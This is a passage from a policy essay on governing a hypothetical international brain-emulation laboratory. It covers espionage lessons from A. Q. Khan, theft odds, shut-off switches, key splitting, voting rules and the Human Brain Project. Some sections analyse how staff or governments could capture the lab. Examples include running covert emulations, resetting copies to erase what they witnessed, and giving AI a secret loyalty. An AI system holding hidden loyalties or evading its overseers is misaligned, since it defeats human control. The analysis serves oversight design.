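A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s. He got them through Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company, after taking a job in May 1972 with FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* describes the Dutch security check as a questionnaire, on which Khan claimed he would soon become a Dutch citizen.

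Within a week, Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo (Laufer 2005, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*). He had no clearance for the site but went there often with his employers' consent. In late 1974 the project needed papers on its advanced German centrifuges translated into Dutch, and Khan spent 16 days working on them unsupervised. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, and Khan later supplied centrifuges or their parts to Iran and Libya.

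*Part 1* (2021), the first in a series of posts about Khan based on archive documents, uses a British government file to describe how he got the technology he is often accused of stealing. His clearance should have kept him away from the project's secret papers, but a misunderstanding put him to work on them. His employers let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. The file contains no sign that he arrived in 1972 intending to spy, but one file from one government can't settle the question. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. That September, according to Laufer, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services.

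Even a thorough check of Khan in 1972 might have found nothing, because he may not yet have had a reason to betray anyone. An emulation laboratory that ran for decades would have to keep checking its staff as politics changed.

Urenco's rules should have kept Khan out. Under its treaty, a joint committee of the three governments had to approve anyone from a fourth country who would see confidential information. Norman Lamont, then a junior energy minister, told the British Parliament that nobody had asked the committee to clear Khan, and that the Dutch had not reported the breach to it until long afterwards (Hansard 1979). The three governments had agreed on common rules, but each was responsible for applying them in its own country. In January 1980 an MP asked the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, whether the Dutch had explained a four-year delay. She replied that a confidential Dutch report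 had examined how far officials understood the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard 1980).

The delay may have helped Pakistan. In August 1975 it began buying inverters, which control centrifuge motors, from European suppliers. Britain did not restrict inverter exports until November 1978. Tam Dalyell, the MP who had raised the affair in Parliament, argued that Britain would probably have acted sooner if the Dutch had told it about Khan.

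Pressure from a country outside the project may also explain why the Dutch did not arrest Khan. According to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister at the time, later said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him and learn more. Laufer also reports that American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. The United States was not a partner in Urenco, but the outcome affected Britain and West Germany, which were partners.

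### A way in for every member

The 1946 board wanted its agency to recruit "on a truly international basis" and to pay attention to the balance of nationalities. The members of an emulation laboratory would insist on the same thing, because few governments would trust a place where none of their own people worked. But this would let every member's intelligence service put forward candidates. The laboratory would struggle to check them, since most of the useful records about a candidate are in that person's home country. Groves relied on a British government that was honest but mistaken, whereas the laboratory might have to rely on governments that were vouching for their own spies. Even a loyal employee might have parents at home whom the government there could threaten.

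In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) raise the same worry about American AI companies. They claim the Chinese state has almost certainly penetrated every leading laboratory, partly through staff with family or financial ties to China. They interviewed over 100 specialists, but many sources are anonymous and parts of the published text are blacked out, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. They are also arguing for a particular solution, a superintelligence project built, secured and controlled in America. A laboratory that depended on Chinese membership could not adopt that solution.

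A mixed staff can also make theft harder. The laboratory could require two people from rival countries to be present whenever anyone opened the file store. An American and a Chinese technician would probably be less likely to conspire than two colleagues from the same country. They would also have time to notice a theft, because a copy of a 4-petabyte emulation file would fill about 130 large drives. The laboratory could slow theft over the network by limiting its outside connection to one gigabit per second. Sending the file would then take about a year, or less if it were compressed.

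These precautions would do much less to protect know-how. Khan was seen at Almelo carrying a writing pad, which is enough for a list of suppliers. Know-how is less dangerous than a file, because whoever received it would still have to scan a brain. But as imaging gets cheaper, know-how will save a rival more and more of the remaining work.

### One target or ten

If there are fewer laboratories, thieves have fewer targets, but each one is more tempting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of several licensed laboratories has a 2% chance of having an emulation file stolen in any year, while a single international laboratory has a 5% chance. If *n* laboratories each face a yearly chance *p*, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

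| Laboratories | Yearly chance at each | At least one theft in a year | At least one in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 64% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 55% |
| 3 | 2% | 6% | 70% |
| 4 | 2% | 8% | 80% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 98% |

The single laboratory is much safer than ten laboratories, slightly safer than three and slightly more dangerous than two. It would be more dangerous than ten if its own risk rose above 18% a year, or if better security brought the risk at each of the ten below about 0.5%.

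The result also depends on the assumption that thefts are independent. If all ten laboratories used the same security system, a spy who found a way into one could probably get into the others. In the extreme case, thieves would rob either all of them or none in any given year, and the chance of a theft would fall to 2% a year, or 33% over 20 years. A theft would then be less likely than at the single laboratory, but far worse if it happened.

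The table also counts the theft of one file the same as the theft of ten. If ten laboratories hold one emulation file each, thieves will take an average of 0.2 files a year. If a single laboratory holds all ten and each theft takes them all, the average is 0.5. Ten laboratories are therefore better if the harm grows with the number of people stolen, but a single laboratory is better if most of the harm comes from the first theft. The latter seems more likely, because a thief with one file can run as many copies as there are chips for.

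Nobody knows the real rates, but history suggests that 5% a year may be much too low. Los Alamos opened in 1943, and by 1945 several people there, including Fuchs, were spying for the Soviet Union. Khan had copied Urenco's designs within six years of its founding treaty. These cases are famous because the thefts happened, so they can't be used to estimate an average rate. But an emulation laboratory with a worldwide monopoly would resemble Los Alamos more than an ordinary research institute. If its risk were 20% a year, it would be more dangerous than ten laboratories with a risk of 2% each.

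The calculation leaves out governments that run their own laboratories and could order them to copy an emulation. Ten national laboratories could give ten governments access to emulations from the start. The advantage is that no government would be the only one with an emulation, which the 1946 board thought mattered most.

### Immunity, neutrality and shut-off switches

Treaties usually protect international organisations from the countries they stand in. The host's police may not enter the buildings without permission, and its courts may not try staff for their official work. Such rules would give an employee a lawful reason to refuse a secret order, and the host would have to break a treaty openly to seize the laboratory. But the rules would not stop the host from tapping a cable, and they could also protect a thief, because the police would need permission to search an office. Other countries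 may be able to do little about an open breach by a powerful host. In the Palestinian case, the Assembly could let its guests speak by video but could not get them into New York.

A small neutral country would probably be a better host than a great power. It would have fewer chips with which to run a stolen emulation, and it would suffer more if the members punished it. The United States and China also might not accept each other's territory. But a small country's security service might be unable to stop the members' spies. The country might also give in to pressure, as the Netherlands did if Lubbers's account is right, although the Netherlands was an American ally and a neutral country might resist better.

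The most detailed proposal for controlling a host is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought. It proposes a joint AGI project founded by nine countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would host half of the computing power and the other founders would host the rest. All nine governments would have access to switches that can shut down the data centres, mainly in case the United States tries to take the finished AGI for itself.

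The author presents the plan as unfinished and probably wrong in its details. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, says the United States might well refuse to accept the switches. It suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be allowed to destroy its own if it thinks the others are cheating. This would work best if the chips were in different countries, because the host of a single site could surround all of them at once.

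The host could also cut the line between a foreign capital and its switch. It would be safer to have the computers stop unless they regularly received permission from enough members, because cutting the line would then stop the emulation. The host's engineers might be able to remove this mechanism, but if that took them several weeks, the other members would regain a little of the warning time that the 1946 board wanted.

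The members would have to decide how many of them must agree to stop the work. If any one of nine could stop it, and each had a 2% chance of doing so for bad reasons in a given year, the laboratory would face a 17% yearly chance of a needless shutdown. Requiring several members to agree would make a needless shutdown less likely, but it would also slow their response in an emergency. No switch at the laboratory could stop a copy of an emulation already running somewhere else.

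### Splitting the key

Encryption would make a stolen emulation file useless to anyone without the key, so the laboratory would mainly have to protect the key. Harris and Harris mention that Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that gave them access to encrypted data on the company's cloud servers. The obvious precaution is to split the key and store the parts in separate places.

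In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method of splitting a key so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it together, but fewer cannot. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Whoever splits the key draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at height 7, with a random slope, say 3. At positions 1, 2 and 3 the line has heights 10, 13 and 16, and each person gets one of these points. Any two people can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One person alone learns nothing useful, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

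To make five of nine holders necessary, the laboratory would replace the line with a curve of the form

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴,

where *s* is the key and the other four numbers are random. Each holder gets one point on the curve. Five points determine the curve and therefore *s*, but four do not. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that four holders learn nothing at all about the key. Four of the nine could also lose their shares, or refuse to cooperate, without locking the others out.

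If a spy had a 10% chance of stealing each of the nine holders' shares, and the attempts were independent, the chance of getting at least five would be less than one in a thousand. But governments are not independent of one another. Five of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal belong to the Five Eyes, an alliance of English-speaking countries that share intelligence. With a threshold of five, that alliance could open the file by itself. Forethought proposes a threshold of two-thirds of the founders, or six of nine, so the alliance would need one more country. If China joined an emulation laboratory, it would want to be sure that America's allies could not reach the threshold without China's share.

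Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and requiring this agreement to decrypt them, but only "if technically feasible". This is clearly feasible for a stored file. A running emulation is much harder to protect, because ordinary computers have to decrypt data before they can use it. Once five governments had agreed to run an emulation, its wiring would be readable in the memory of thousands of chips, all in the host's territory. Some chips can encrypt data whenever it leaves the processor, but a host that controlled the building could attack the hardware for as long as it liked.

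The members could reduce the exposure by running an emulation for short sessions and then wiping the machines. But a laboratory that wanted years of work from its emulations would have to keep them running for much of that time. A scan would be exposed in the same way, since the tracing software and the people who correct its mistakes need access to the images.

In principle, computers in several countries could run the emulation together without any of them holding the whole file in readable form. Cryptographers know how to do this for small calculations, but distance alone would make it very slow for a brain. The model updates every neuron in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and light takes about 40 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre from Geneva to Beijing. If the computers had to exchange even one message per step, the emulation would run at least 400 times slower than real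 time.

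## Who would control the laboratory, and could it be captured?

Split keys and shut-off switches protect an emulation from thieves and, to some extent, from the host, but not from the governments entitled to use them if those governments agree on a bad purpose. Capture means that a state, a faction or a group of staff gains control of the laboratory against the purposes of its members. A captured laboratory could keep its guards, budget and legal monopoly, and might look much the same from outside.

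Capturing an emulation laboratory could do more harm than capturing CERN, because the captors would control emulated people as well as equipment, and could copy whichever people proved obedient.

### Copying the loyal

A ruler needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how emulation might remove this difficulty. The operators would save an emulation's complete state, so that every copy started with the same motives and loyalties. They would check those loyalties by giving copies psychological tests, putting them in staged situations and examining the software directly. Once they had a version they trusted, they would run as many copies as their computers allowed. Experience might slowly change a copy's loyalties, so after a short period of work they would delete it and start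 a new one from the same saved state.

Shulman calls a group of emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for aims they share. Most people would object to being deleted after an afternoon's work, but a captor would need to find only one suitable volunteer who didn't. Some people think that losing a copy made last night is no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as another copy carries on. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. The survey didn't ask about copies that exist side by side, so it is weak evidence about attitudes to deletion.

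With enough computers, a government could staff its whole army, police force and bureaucracy with copies of one emulation, all started from the same saved state. Shulman imagines perhaps one copy for every other resident. The police would never change sides, and he points out that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution as well as "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

### What fifty emulations could do

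Nobody could build that force at the prices now forecast. The 2026 memo projects a world stock equivalent to 100 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. One per cent of that stock would run about 50 emulations at up to about five times human speed. If resets removed the need for sleep, each emulation could work nearly 44,000 subjective hours a year at top speed, against about 2,000 for a full-time employee. The 50 emulations would then do the work of about 1,100 people, and renting their chips would cost $17.5 billion a year. A government would need 2,000 times the projected stock to give each resident of a country of 10 million an emulated watcher.

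A government would also have ways to watch people that need fewer chips. The memo estimates that the 20,000 chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model. The pause would probably leave existing models in use, and a government that wanted to read everybody's messages would use those. Emulations would help only where it needed human judgement that it could trust completely.

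A captor could afford to test for loyalty and select an extremely reliable emulation long before it could afford to run an army of them. At five times human speed, an hour of an emulated person's time costs about $8,000, so a thousand one-hour staged tests would cost $8 million.

A few dozen reliable copies could help a conspiracy stay secret. Suppose each human accomplice has an independent 5% chance (an invented figure) of reporting the plot. A plot that needs 50 people has only an 8% chance of staying secret. If copies of one person replace 45 of them, and those copies all make the same choice, the chance rises to 74%. Real copies would diverge as their experiences differed, but frequent resets would limit that.

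The members might also ask the emulations for advice on whether it was safe to end the pause. If all fifty came from one person, their agreement might look like a consensus but would count for little more than one opinion. Whoever chose the person to scan would therefore have a large influence on the advice.

Cheaper emulation would change the numbers a great deal:

| Chips for one emulation | Basis | Copies on 1% of the 2027 stock |
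|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | Survey's figure for arithmetic, with no shortcut | 7 |
| 20,000 | Memo's central estimate | 50 |
| 2,000 | Assumed tenfold saving | 500 |
| 15 | Distillation into a small neural network | 67,000 |

Sixty-seven thousand copies would be a force roughly the size of the British Army. They couldn't carry rifles without robots, but they could run a security service. A distilled copy might come to behave less like the original over months, but Shulman's method deletes each copy after a short time, so a network that imitated a loyal official well for one afternoon might be enough.

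The last row is speculative because nobody has distilled an emulation. But the members would write the laboratory's charter years before they knew what an emulation would cost, and those who gained from it would resist changing it later. So it would make sense to write the charter on the assumption that copies will be cheap.

### One project or several

The closest published debate is about AGI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage favours pooling resources from many countries and companies in one civilian project, perhaps spread over several sites, so that AGI is safe and secure and serves the global interest. He isn't sure it is the right plan overall.

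Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson are more doubtful in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They accept that a single Western project would reduce racing between Western companies, but say that teams inside it might still race one another and that governments could restrain several companies by regulation. Competitors also have a reason to examine each other's products and expose faults. China might respond to a merged American effort by speeding up its own. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but spies would put more effort into trying.

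The main worry about a single AI project is that it would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any of several competitors, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. The public would have less access to advanced AI, because no one would compete to sell it. The project would also become more entangled with the government, partly because there is only one president to deal with it. In these conditions, a small group could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve particular people.

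The project's founders could write rules against all this, but Forethought argues that such rules would be less robust than competition, because the people in charge could go back on them. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances. They consider the overall effect of centralising very unclear, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad".

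William MacAskill, who drafted a plan for a nine-country AGI project for Forethought, argues that shared ownership by democracies would make capture less likely. Each country would demand checks because it would fear being disempowered by the others. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a coalition is unlikely to have a majority who do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that if one member turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. The survey measured opinions about government in general, so it is weak evidence of how those countries would run a laboratory.

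MacAskill also lists risks of his own plan, including bureaucracy, bad decisions and more concentrated power than under well-regulated private development. In a footnote to the version in Forethought's newsletter, he writes that he has become more hesitant since the first draft. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself less explosively than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make it safe.

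Neither reason has much to do with emulation. MacAskill's main reason for wanting a monopoly, to gain time to slow AI down at the critical moment, doesn't carry over either, because the pause would already have slowed AI down. The fear that the first successful project becomes a world government depends on a sudden leap to superintelligence. A laboratory with fifty emulations could not resist its members' armies. Those armies are therefore a decent answer for now to Hadshar and Davidson's question about what would stop the laboratory, but they would be a much worse one if copies became cheap.

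Their point about outsiders applies to emulation almost unchanged, because an exclusive right would leave few people outside the laboratory able to check its work. The public would not buy emulated labour from anyone at $40,000 an hour, so the point about public access hardly applies.

The restraint that members place on each other also carries over, but not all the members would be democracies. With China as a member, an emulation laboratory would have to rely on rivalry between the Chinese and American governments for that restraint, and rivals who watch each other closely may agree on very little.

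### Plan A's case for spreading power

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, combines its pause with a wider spread of power. In its scenario, called Plan A, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. AI Futures Project had earlier predicted that the present race would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and Plan A is meant to avoid both.

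Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be "terrible", because a few chief executives or one president would command armies of artificial geniuses. A president can't easily use a nuclear arsenal to become a dictator at home, he said, but superintelligence would be very effective in domestic politics. Publishing the research would let people see what values a company was putting into its AI. The plan he co-wrote has no single global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and every country can check what the others are doing. If the deal collapsed, new data centres would face destruction so that nobody could exploit the computing power built up under it.

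Plan A spreads power more evenly among companies than among governments. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, describes the United States and China as setting the pace together. Other countries share the benefits and become "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". One reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan accepts that the two governments might drift into a more authoritarian version, but replies that the same is true of the alternatives and that this plan at least spreads advanced AI more widely and keeps more of it in public view.

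Kokotajlo's objection to one president with an army of geniuses would also apply to emulations once they were cheap enough to form an army, so Plan A's reasoning favours several laboratories. But the plan makes sharing safer by capping every company's capability, and emulation has no obvious equivalent, because a laboratory with one working emulation can copy it. Publication is also riskier for emulation, because detailed scanning methods would save a hidden rival years of work as well as helping outsiders check the laboratory. At present prices, spreading power would probably mean three or four sites rather than dozens, each under a government or group of governments.

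### Who can command and who can block

The voting rules in Forethought's draft treaty show how easily one country can dominate a project with many members. The United States gets 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders share 15%. Countries that have kept to the rules share 10%, and other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23%. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies get none. A simple majority settles ordinary questions, so the United States can decide all of them alone.

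According to the proposal's summary, major decisions, such as deploying a model, excluding a member or amending the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty mentions only the votes. The difference matters a great deal, because under the summary's rule more than a third of the founders could block a decision however few votes they held.

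If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders together would have 67%, barely enough to pass a major decision. But if companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The United States, with 52% of the equity, would then hold 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds, and could rewrite the treaty by itself. This assumes that the threshold is two-thirds of all existing votes, which the draft doesn't specify.

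| Equity that carries votes | American share of votes | Support the US needs if only votes count | Support it needs if founders must also agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | Holders of nearly 15 more points | The same, including at least five other founders |
| 77 points, with companies holding 23 | 67.5% | None | Five other founders |
| The founders' 67 points only | 77.6% | None | Five other founders |

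In every row, the United States can block any major decision. The other eight founders together hold only 15 points, too few to block one by their votes, but any four of them can block one under the founders' rule. MacAskill admits that his plan underrepresents most of humanity, but thinks it may still be the best feasible one, because the project needs the United States, which he assumes would not accept less influence.

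China would be very unlikely to give up its own emulation work for a laboratory on these terms. The laboratory could instead have ten members, with 34 votes each for the United States and China and 4 each for the other eight. Neither large member could win an ordinary vote without the other or at least five of the small ones. Each could block a major decision alone, because the other members' 66 votes would fall just short of the required two-thirds. But the United States and China together would have 68 votes, enough to overrule all eight small members. Requiring seven of the ten members to agree as well would prevent this, because the two would then need five small members to join them, so any four could block them.

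Such a rule would often produce deadlock. Deadlock is fairly safe when the proposal is to scan somebody or run more copies, because nothing happens. It would be dangerous if agents of one large member had stolen a file and the other members wanted to expel that member. The treaty could stop an accused member from voting on its own case, but if China were the accused, the United States would have 34 of the remaining 66 votes, a majority by itself. The treaty would therefore have to keep requiring a minimum number of members to agree, even in those cases.

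Anyone trying to capture the laboratory would also look at which questions count as ordinary rather than major. Forethought's list of major decisions leaves out budgets and the appointment of security staff, and the draft treaty does not specify who decides whether a question is major. An emulation laboratory's list would need to cover who is scanned, how many copies are made, what tasks they do, any changes to their minds, and who is appointed to keep the records of these things.

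Forethought's note on world government recommends fixing each country's votes in advance. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens faster than the others. The same risk applies to emulations, and the members could address it with a one-sentence rule that copies don't affect voting weights. The note also recommends a temporary arrangement that the members must renegotiate after some years. For emulation, they should do this before the first human scan, while no member has a working emulation to lose.

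### Safeguards against a majority and against staff

A determined majority can lawfully change budgets, rules and appointments, while staff who collude can break the rules without winning a vote. A safeguard that stops one may not stop the other.

A board with the power to stop work could not restrain a majority that appoints the whole board. Each member would have to choose its own director for a fixed term, and a minority of directors would need the right to stop a run. For example, any two of ten directors might be able to suspend work for thirty days, after which an extension would require a vote. The time limit would reduce the harm from a frivolous objection, but the same two directors could object again the next month unless the charter prevented it.

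Colluding staff could run an emulation without telling the board, so the board would need its own electricity meters and chip records. A secret emulation on 20,000 chips would add as much as 14 megawatts to the laboratory's load, which a meter would show. An emulation on 15 chips would add only about ten kilowatts, which could be hidden by ordinary changes in the air conditioning's power use.

Protection for dissenters works best against capture by staff, because a staff conspiracy fails if one person reports it. A majority of governments trying to capture the laboratory could instead dismiss the dissenter or ignore the complaint. The treaty could make that harder by giving every employee the right to report to any member government and to the inspectors, so that no majority controlled the only channel. It could give emulations the same right, but colluding staff could use the same resets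 that keep copies loyal to return an emulation to a state saved before it had seen anything wrong. Records of what each copy saw and said would therefore have to go straight to computers in other countries, where the staff couldn't edit them.

Breaking the rules about who may be scanned would be slower and more expensive than breaking most of the others, because scanning takes months and costs billions. The members might bar serving politicians, soldiers, intelligence officers and the laboratory's own managers from being scanned. They might also require any important task to involve emulations of people from rival countries, and forbid any decision that rests only on copies of one person. A majority that chose all the candidates could still pick sympathisers who met every formal condition, so each bloc should nominate its own candidates and have a limited right to reject the others'.

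Limits on copying are weaker, because extra copies need only chips and a few days. Staff might also alter an emulation's file to change the person's loyalties. Outsiders could detect that by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if the file did. But a fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that the person had concealed before the scan, as Klaus Fuchs concealed his loyalty to the Soviet Union while working on the atomic bomb.

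Outside auditors could look for such problems if they knew what a healthy emulation looked like. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that researchers at competing companies are especially good at catching misconduct in AI, because they have the most relevant skills and the best incentives. The single laboratory would have no competitors, so its auditors would have to be former staff or people who had emulated only flies and mice. A treaty could guarantee their budget and their right to publish, so that a majority couldn't quietly cut their funding or silence them, but they would need many years to gain comparable experience. Several laboratories that audited one another would have that experience from the start, though they might agree to overlook each other's breaches.

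Copying emulations could help with inspection. Shulman proposes joint teams with emulations from each rival power, running inside software that every party can examine. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, in short, public messages so that nobody could hide a code in them. After the visit, the operators would restore the team to its saved state from before the visit, so the inspectors would forget any military secrets they had seen. This would solve much of the problem that wrecked inspections in Iraq, where access to look for weapons also made spying possible. Each power would need an emulation it trusts before the inspections begin, and all of them would need to believe that nobody had tampered with the computers.

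## What would science lose in diversity and speed?

Even if nobody captured the laboratory, it could fail by choosing the wrong way to scan a brain. If there were several laboratories, another might choose a better way. Under an exclusive right, everyone would have to wait for the one laboratory to notice its mistake, and its managers might be slow to admit an error that had cost billions.

### Choices that are still open

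The laboratory would first have to choose a type of microscope. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse very clearly but reveal little of its chemistry, because different receptor proteins look alike and researchers can tag only one or two per slice. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue, can show up to 20 proteins if technicians stain the tissue repeatedly, but the swelling may distort it. At the resolutions now planned, either method might miss gap junctions, the tiny channels that connect some neurons directly. Zanichelli and colleagues also mention X-ray microscopy, which works on much thicker tissue but is less mature.

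The laboratory would also have to decide which molecules to record. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, takes 500 kinds as a reasonable upper limit on the number that matter, but nobody knows the real figure. At four to six kinds per pass, recording even 100 would take 17 to 25 passes over the whole brain. Recording too few kinds could waste both the scan and the brain.

The choice of molecules depends on how the laboratory intends to model a neuron. The simplest models treat a neuron as a point and describe it with five or six numbers. A very detailed model can have 50,000 adjustable numbers for each neuron. More detail isn't always better, because with too little data, many different settings of those numbers will fit the same recordings but behave differently in new situations.

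Finally, the laboratory would have to look for the rules of learning either in cultured neurons, which might not behave as they would in a brain, or in simulated synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that simulation would need 10 to 100 times fewer measurements, because it records every step of a change rather than only the end point. But at present each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

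Schons prefers a third approach to the closely related problem of working out from a dead brain how its neurons behaved when they were alive. Researchers would record the activity of a small piece of living tissue, scan the same piece and train an AI model to predict the activity from the scan. A 2021 experiment on mouse cortex gives this some support, because it found that a synapse's size predicts its strength. But Schons calls the general method unproven and says it might fail entirely.

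Researchers can test most of these choices on small animals. Schons thinks a good emulation of an insect would take three to eight years and about $100 million, which many governments and some charities could afford. If the exclusive right covered only human brains, outsiders could keep testing methods on flies and mice, and the international laboratory could adopt whatever worked. The loss of diversity would be fairly small until the first human scans. If the treaty also stopped outsiders from mapping the synapses of other mammals, violations would be easier to detect, but science would lose much more diversity.

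### Five bets instead of one

Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory trying any one approach to emulation has a 20% chance of success. If five laboratories try five different approaches, and their chances are independent, all five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%.

But the five approaches would probably share some assumptions. They might all assume, for example, that a map of the synapses and a few dozen proteins contains enough information to reproduce a person. If that assumption is false, all five fail. The table keeps each approach's overall chance of success at 20% and varies how much of the risk lies in the shared assumption.

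| Chance the shared assumption is true | Chance each approach works if it is | At least one of three works | At least one of five works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 49% | 67% |
| 40% | 50% | 35% | 39% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% | 25% |

In the bottom row, a second or third laboratory adds almost nothing, because nearly all the uncertainty is about something they share. The middle row seems to fit emulation better, though this is a guess. Laboratories could spread the risk of choosing the wrong microscope by choosing different ones, but they would all depend on the same incomplete knowledge of the biology of learning.

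The example also gives each of the five laboratories as much money as the single one. If they had to split one budget, each would have a lower chance of success. Five would still do better than one as long as each had more than about a 4.4% chance and the risks were independent. Splitting the money might work well for research on flies, which is cheap, but it would work badly for a human scan, because a laboratory with a fifth of the microscopes might not finish a brain for decades.

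### The Human Brain Project

Europe has already committed a lot of money to one plan to model the human brain. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, began simulating pieces of rodent brain in 2005. In 2013 the European Commission chose his much larger Human Brain Project for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1.2 billion. Its central aim was a computer simulation of the whole human brain, with tens of trillions of synapses, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014).

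Haueis and Slaby write in *Brain in the Shell* that the project's leaders planned to concentrate on models and supercomputers because they believed neuroscientists had already collected most of the data needed to understand the brain. Many neuroscientists thought most of that data didn't exist. Some laboratories refused to join at the start because they considered the approach too narrow.

In 2014 the leaders of the Human Brain Project submitted a plan for its next phase that dropped research on cognition and, with it, 18 laboratories. On 7 July, 154 neuroscientists protested in an open letter to the European Commission, which more than 800 eventually signed (Theil, 2015, *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*). The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) criticised the quality of the project's governance and its lack of flexibility and openness.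 The signatories wanted the Commission to examine the project's science and management before renewing its funding, or else to give the money to individual researchers through ordinary grants. They also threatened to boycott the partner projects, which were due to receive about €50 million a year.

The project's board began a mediation that October under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of a German research centre. Before the mediators reported, the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee that included Markram, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015). The mediators' report came out in March 2015. *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* says that all but two of the 27 scientists on the mediation committee agreed with the critics on almost every point. The committee objected that a few leading scientists, notably Markram,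 held too much power, and it told the directors to break the simulation into smaller tasks, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). It also found that money was getting tighter while the scientific goals were widening.

The reforms changed the management more than the science. Amunts, Ebell and colleagues describe a new top board with one representative from each member country, and acknowledge that critics had seen too few checks and balances in the original arrangements (*The Human Brain Project*, 2016). The project's main goal became providing shared databases, software and computers for brain research. Peter Dayan, who had signed the open letter, complained that only a small or modest share of the scientific recommendations had led to real change (Science|Business, *€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract*).

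The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. It produced brain atlases and research software, and scientists used its money for medical work, including a device in Amsterdam that restores some sight to blind people. Its *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* (2023) reports 3,137 publications, 92 patent applications and 155 participating institutions. The total cost, including partners' contributions, was €607 million, about half the amount originally planned.

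The project probably failed to simulate a brain mostly because its goal was out of reach by its deadline. Even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, is more than twenty years after that deadline. In 2013, no one had mapped the synapses of even a fly's whole brain. Ten laboratories with the same goal and deadline would almost certainly all have failed too.

Concentration does more to explain why the project bet so much on that goal. A few people set the direction for more than a hundred institutions, and when they dropped cognition, 18 laboratories lost their place at once. If the Commission had divided the money among independent programmes, one could have tried Markram's approach while others collected the missing data. But the project's institutions were spread over many countries, so the trouble had little to do with putting everyone in one building. The new board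 also shows that a large project can replace its leaders without breaking up.

Outsiders could force that change because the project had no monopoly. Most of the signatories had university posts and other sources of money, so they could threaten a boycott without giving up their careers. In the United States, the BRAIN Initiative funded many independent teams and helped pay for the female fly map finished in 2024. Researchers elsewhere could therefore collect the data while Europe argued about whether to collect it. The comparison is imperfect because the American programme had much more money. According to the website Brewminate, it had received over $3 billion by 2022, several times what the European project spent.

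An emulation laboratory might also be harder to correct because its methods would be harder to change. Haueis and Slaby argue that the European project's standard tools and fixed milestones made results easier to compare but left researchers less free to change their experiments. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would restrict a laboratory in a similar way. They would want an approved layout and a stable list of machines, since every change gives someone an opportunity to hide equipment. But scientists who discover halfway through that they chose the wrong stain or microscope will want to change the whole setup.

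### Rival teams in one institution

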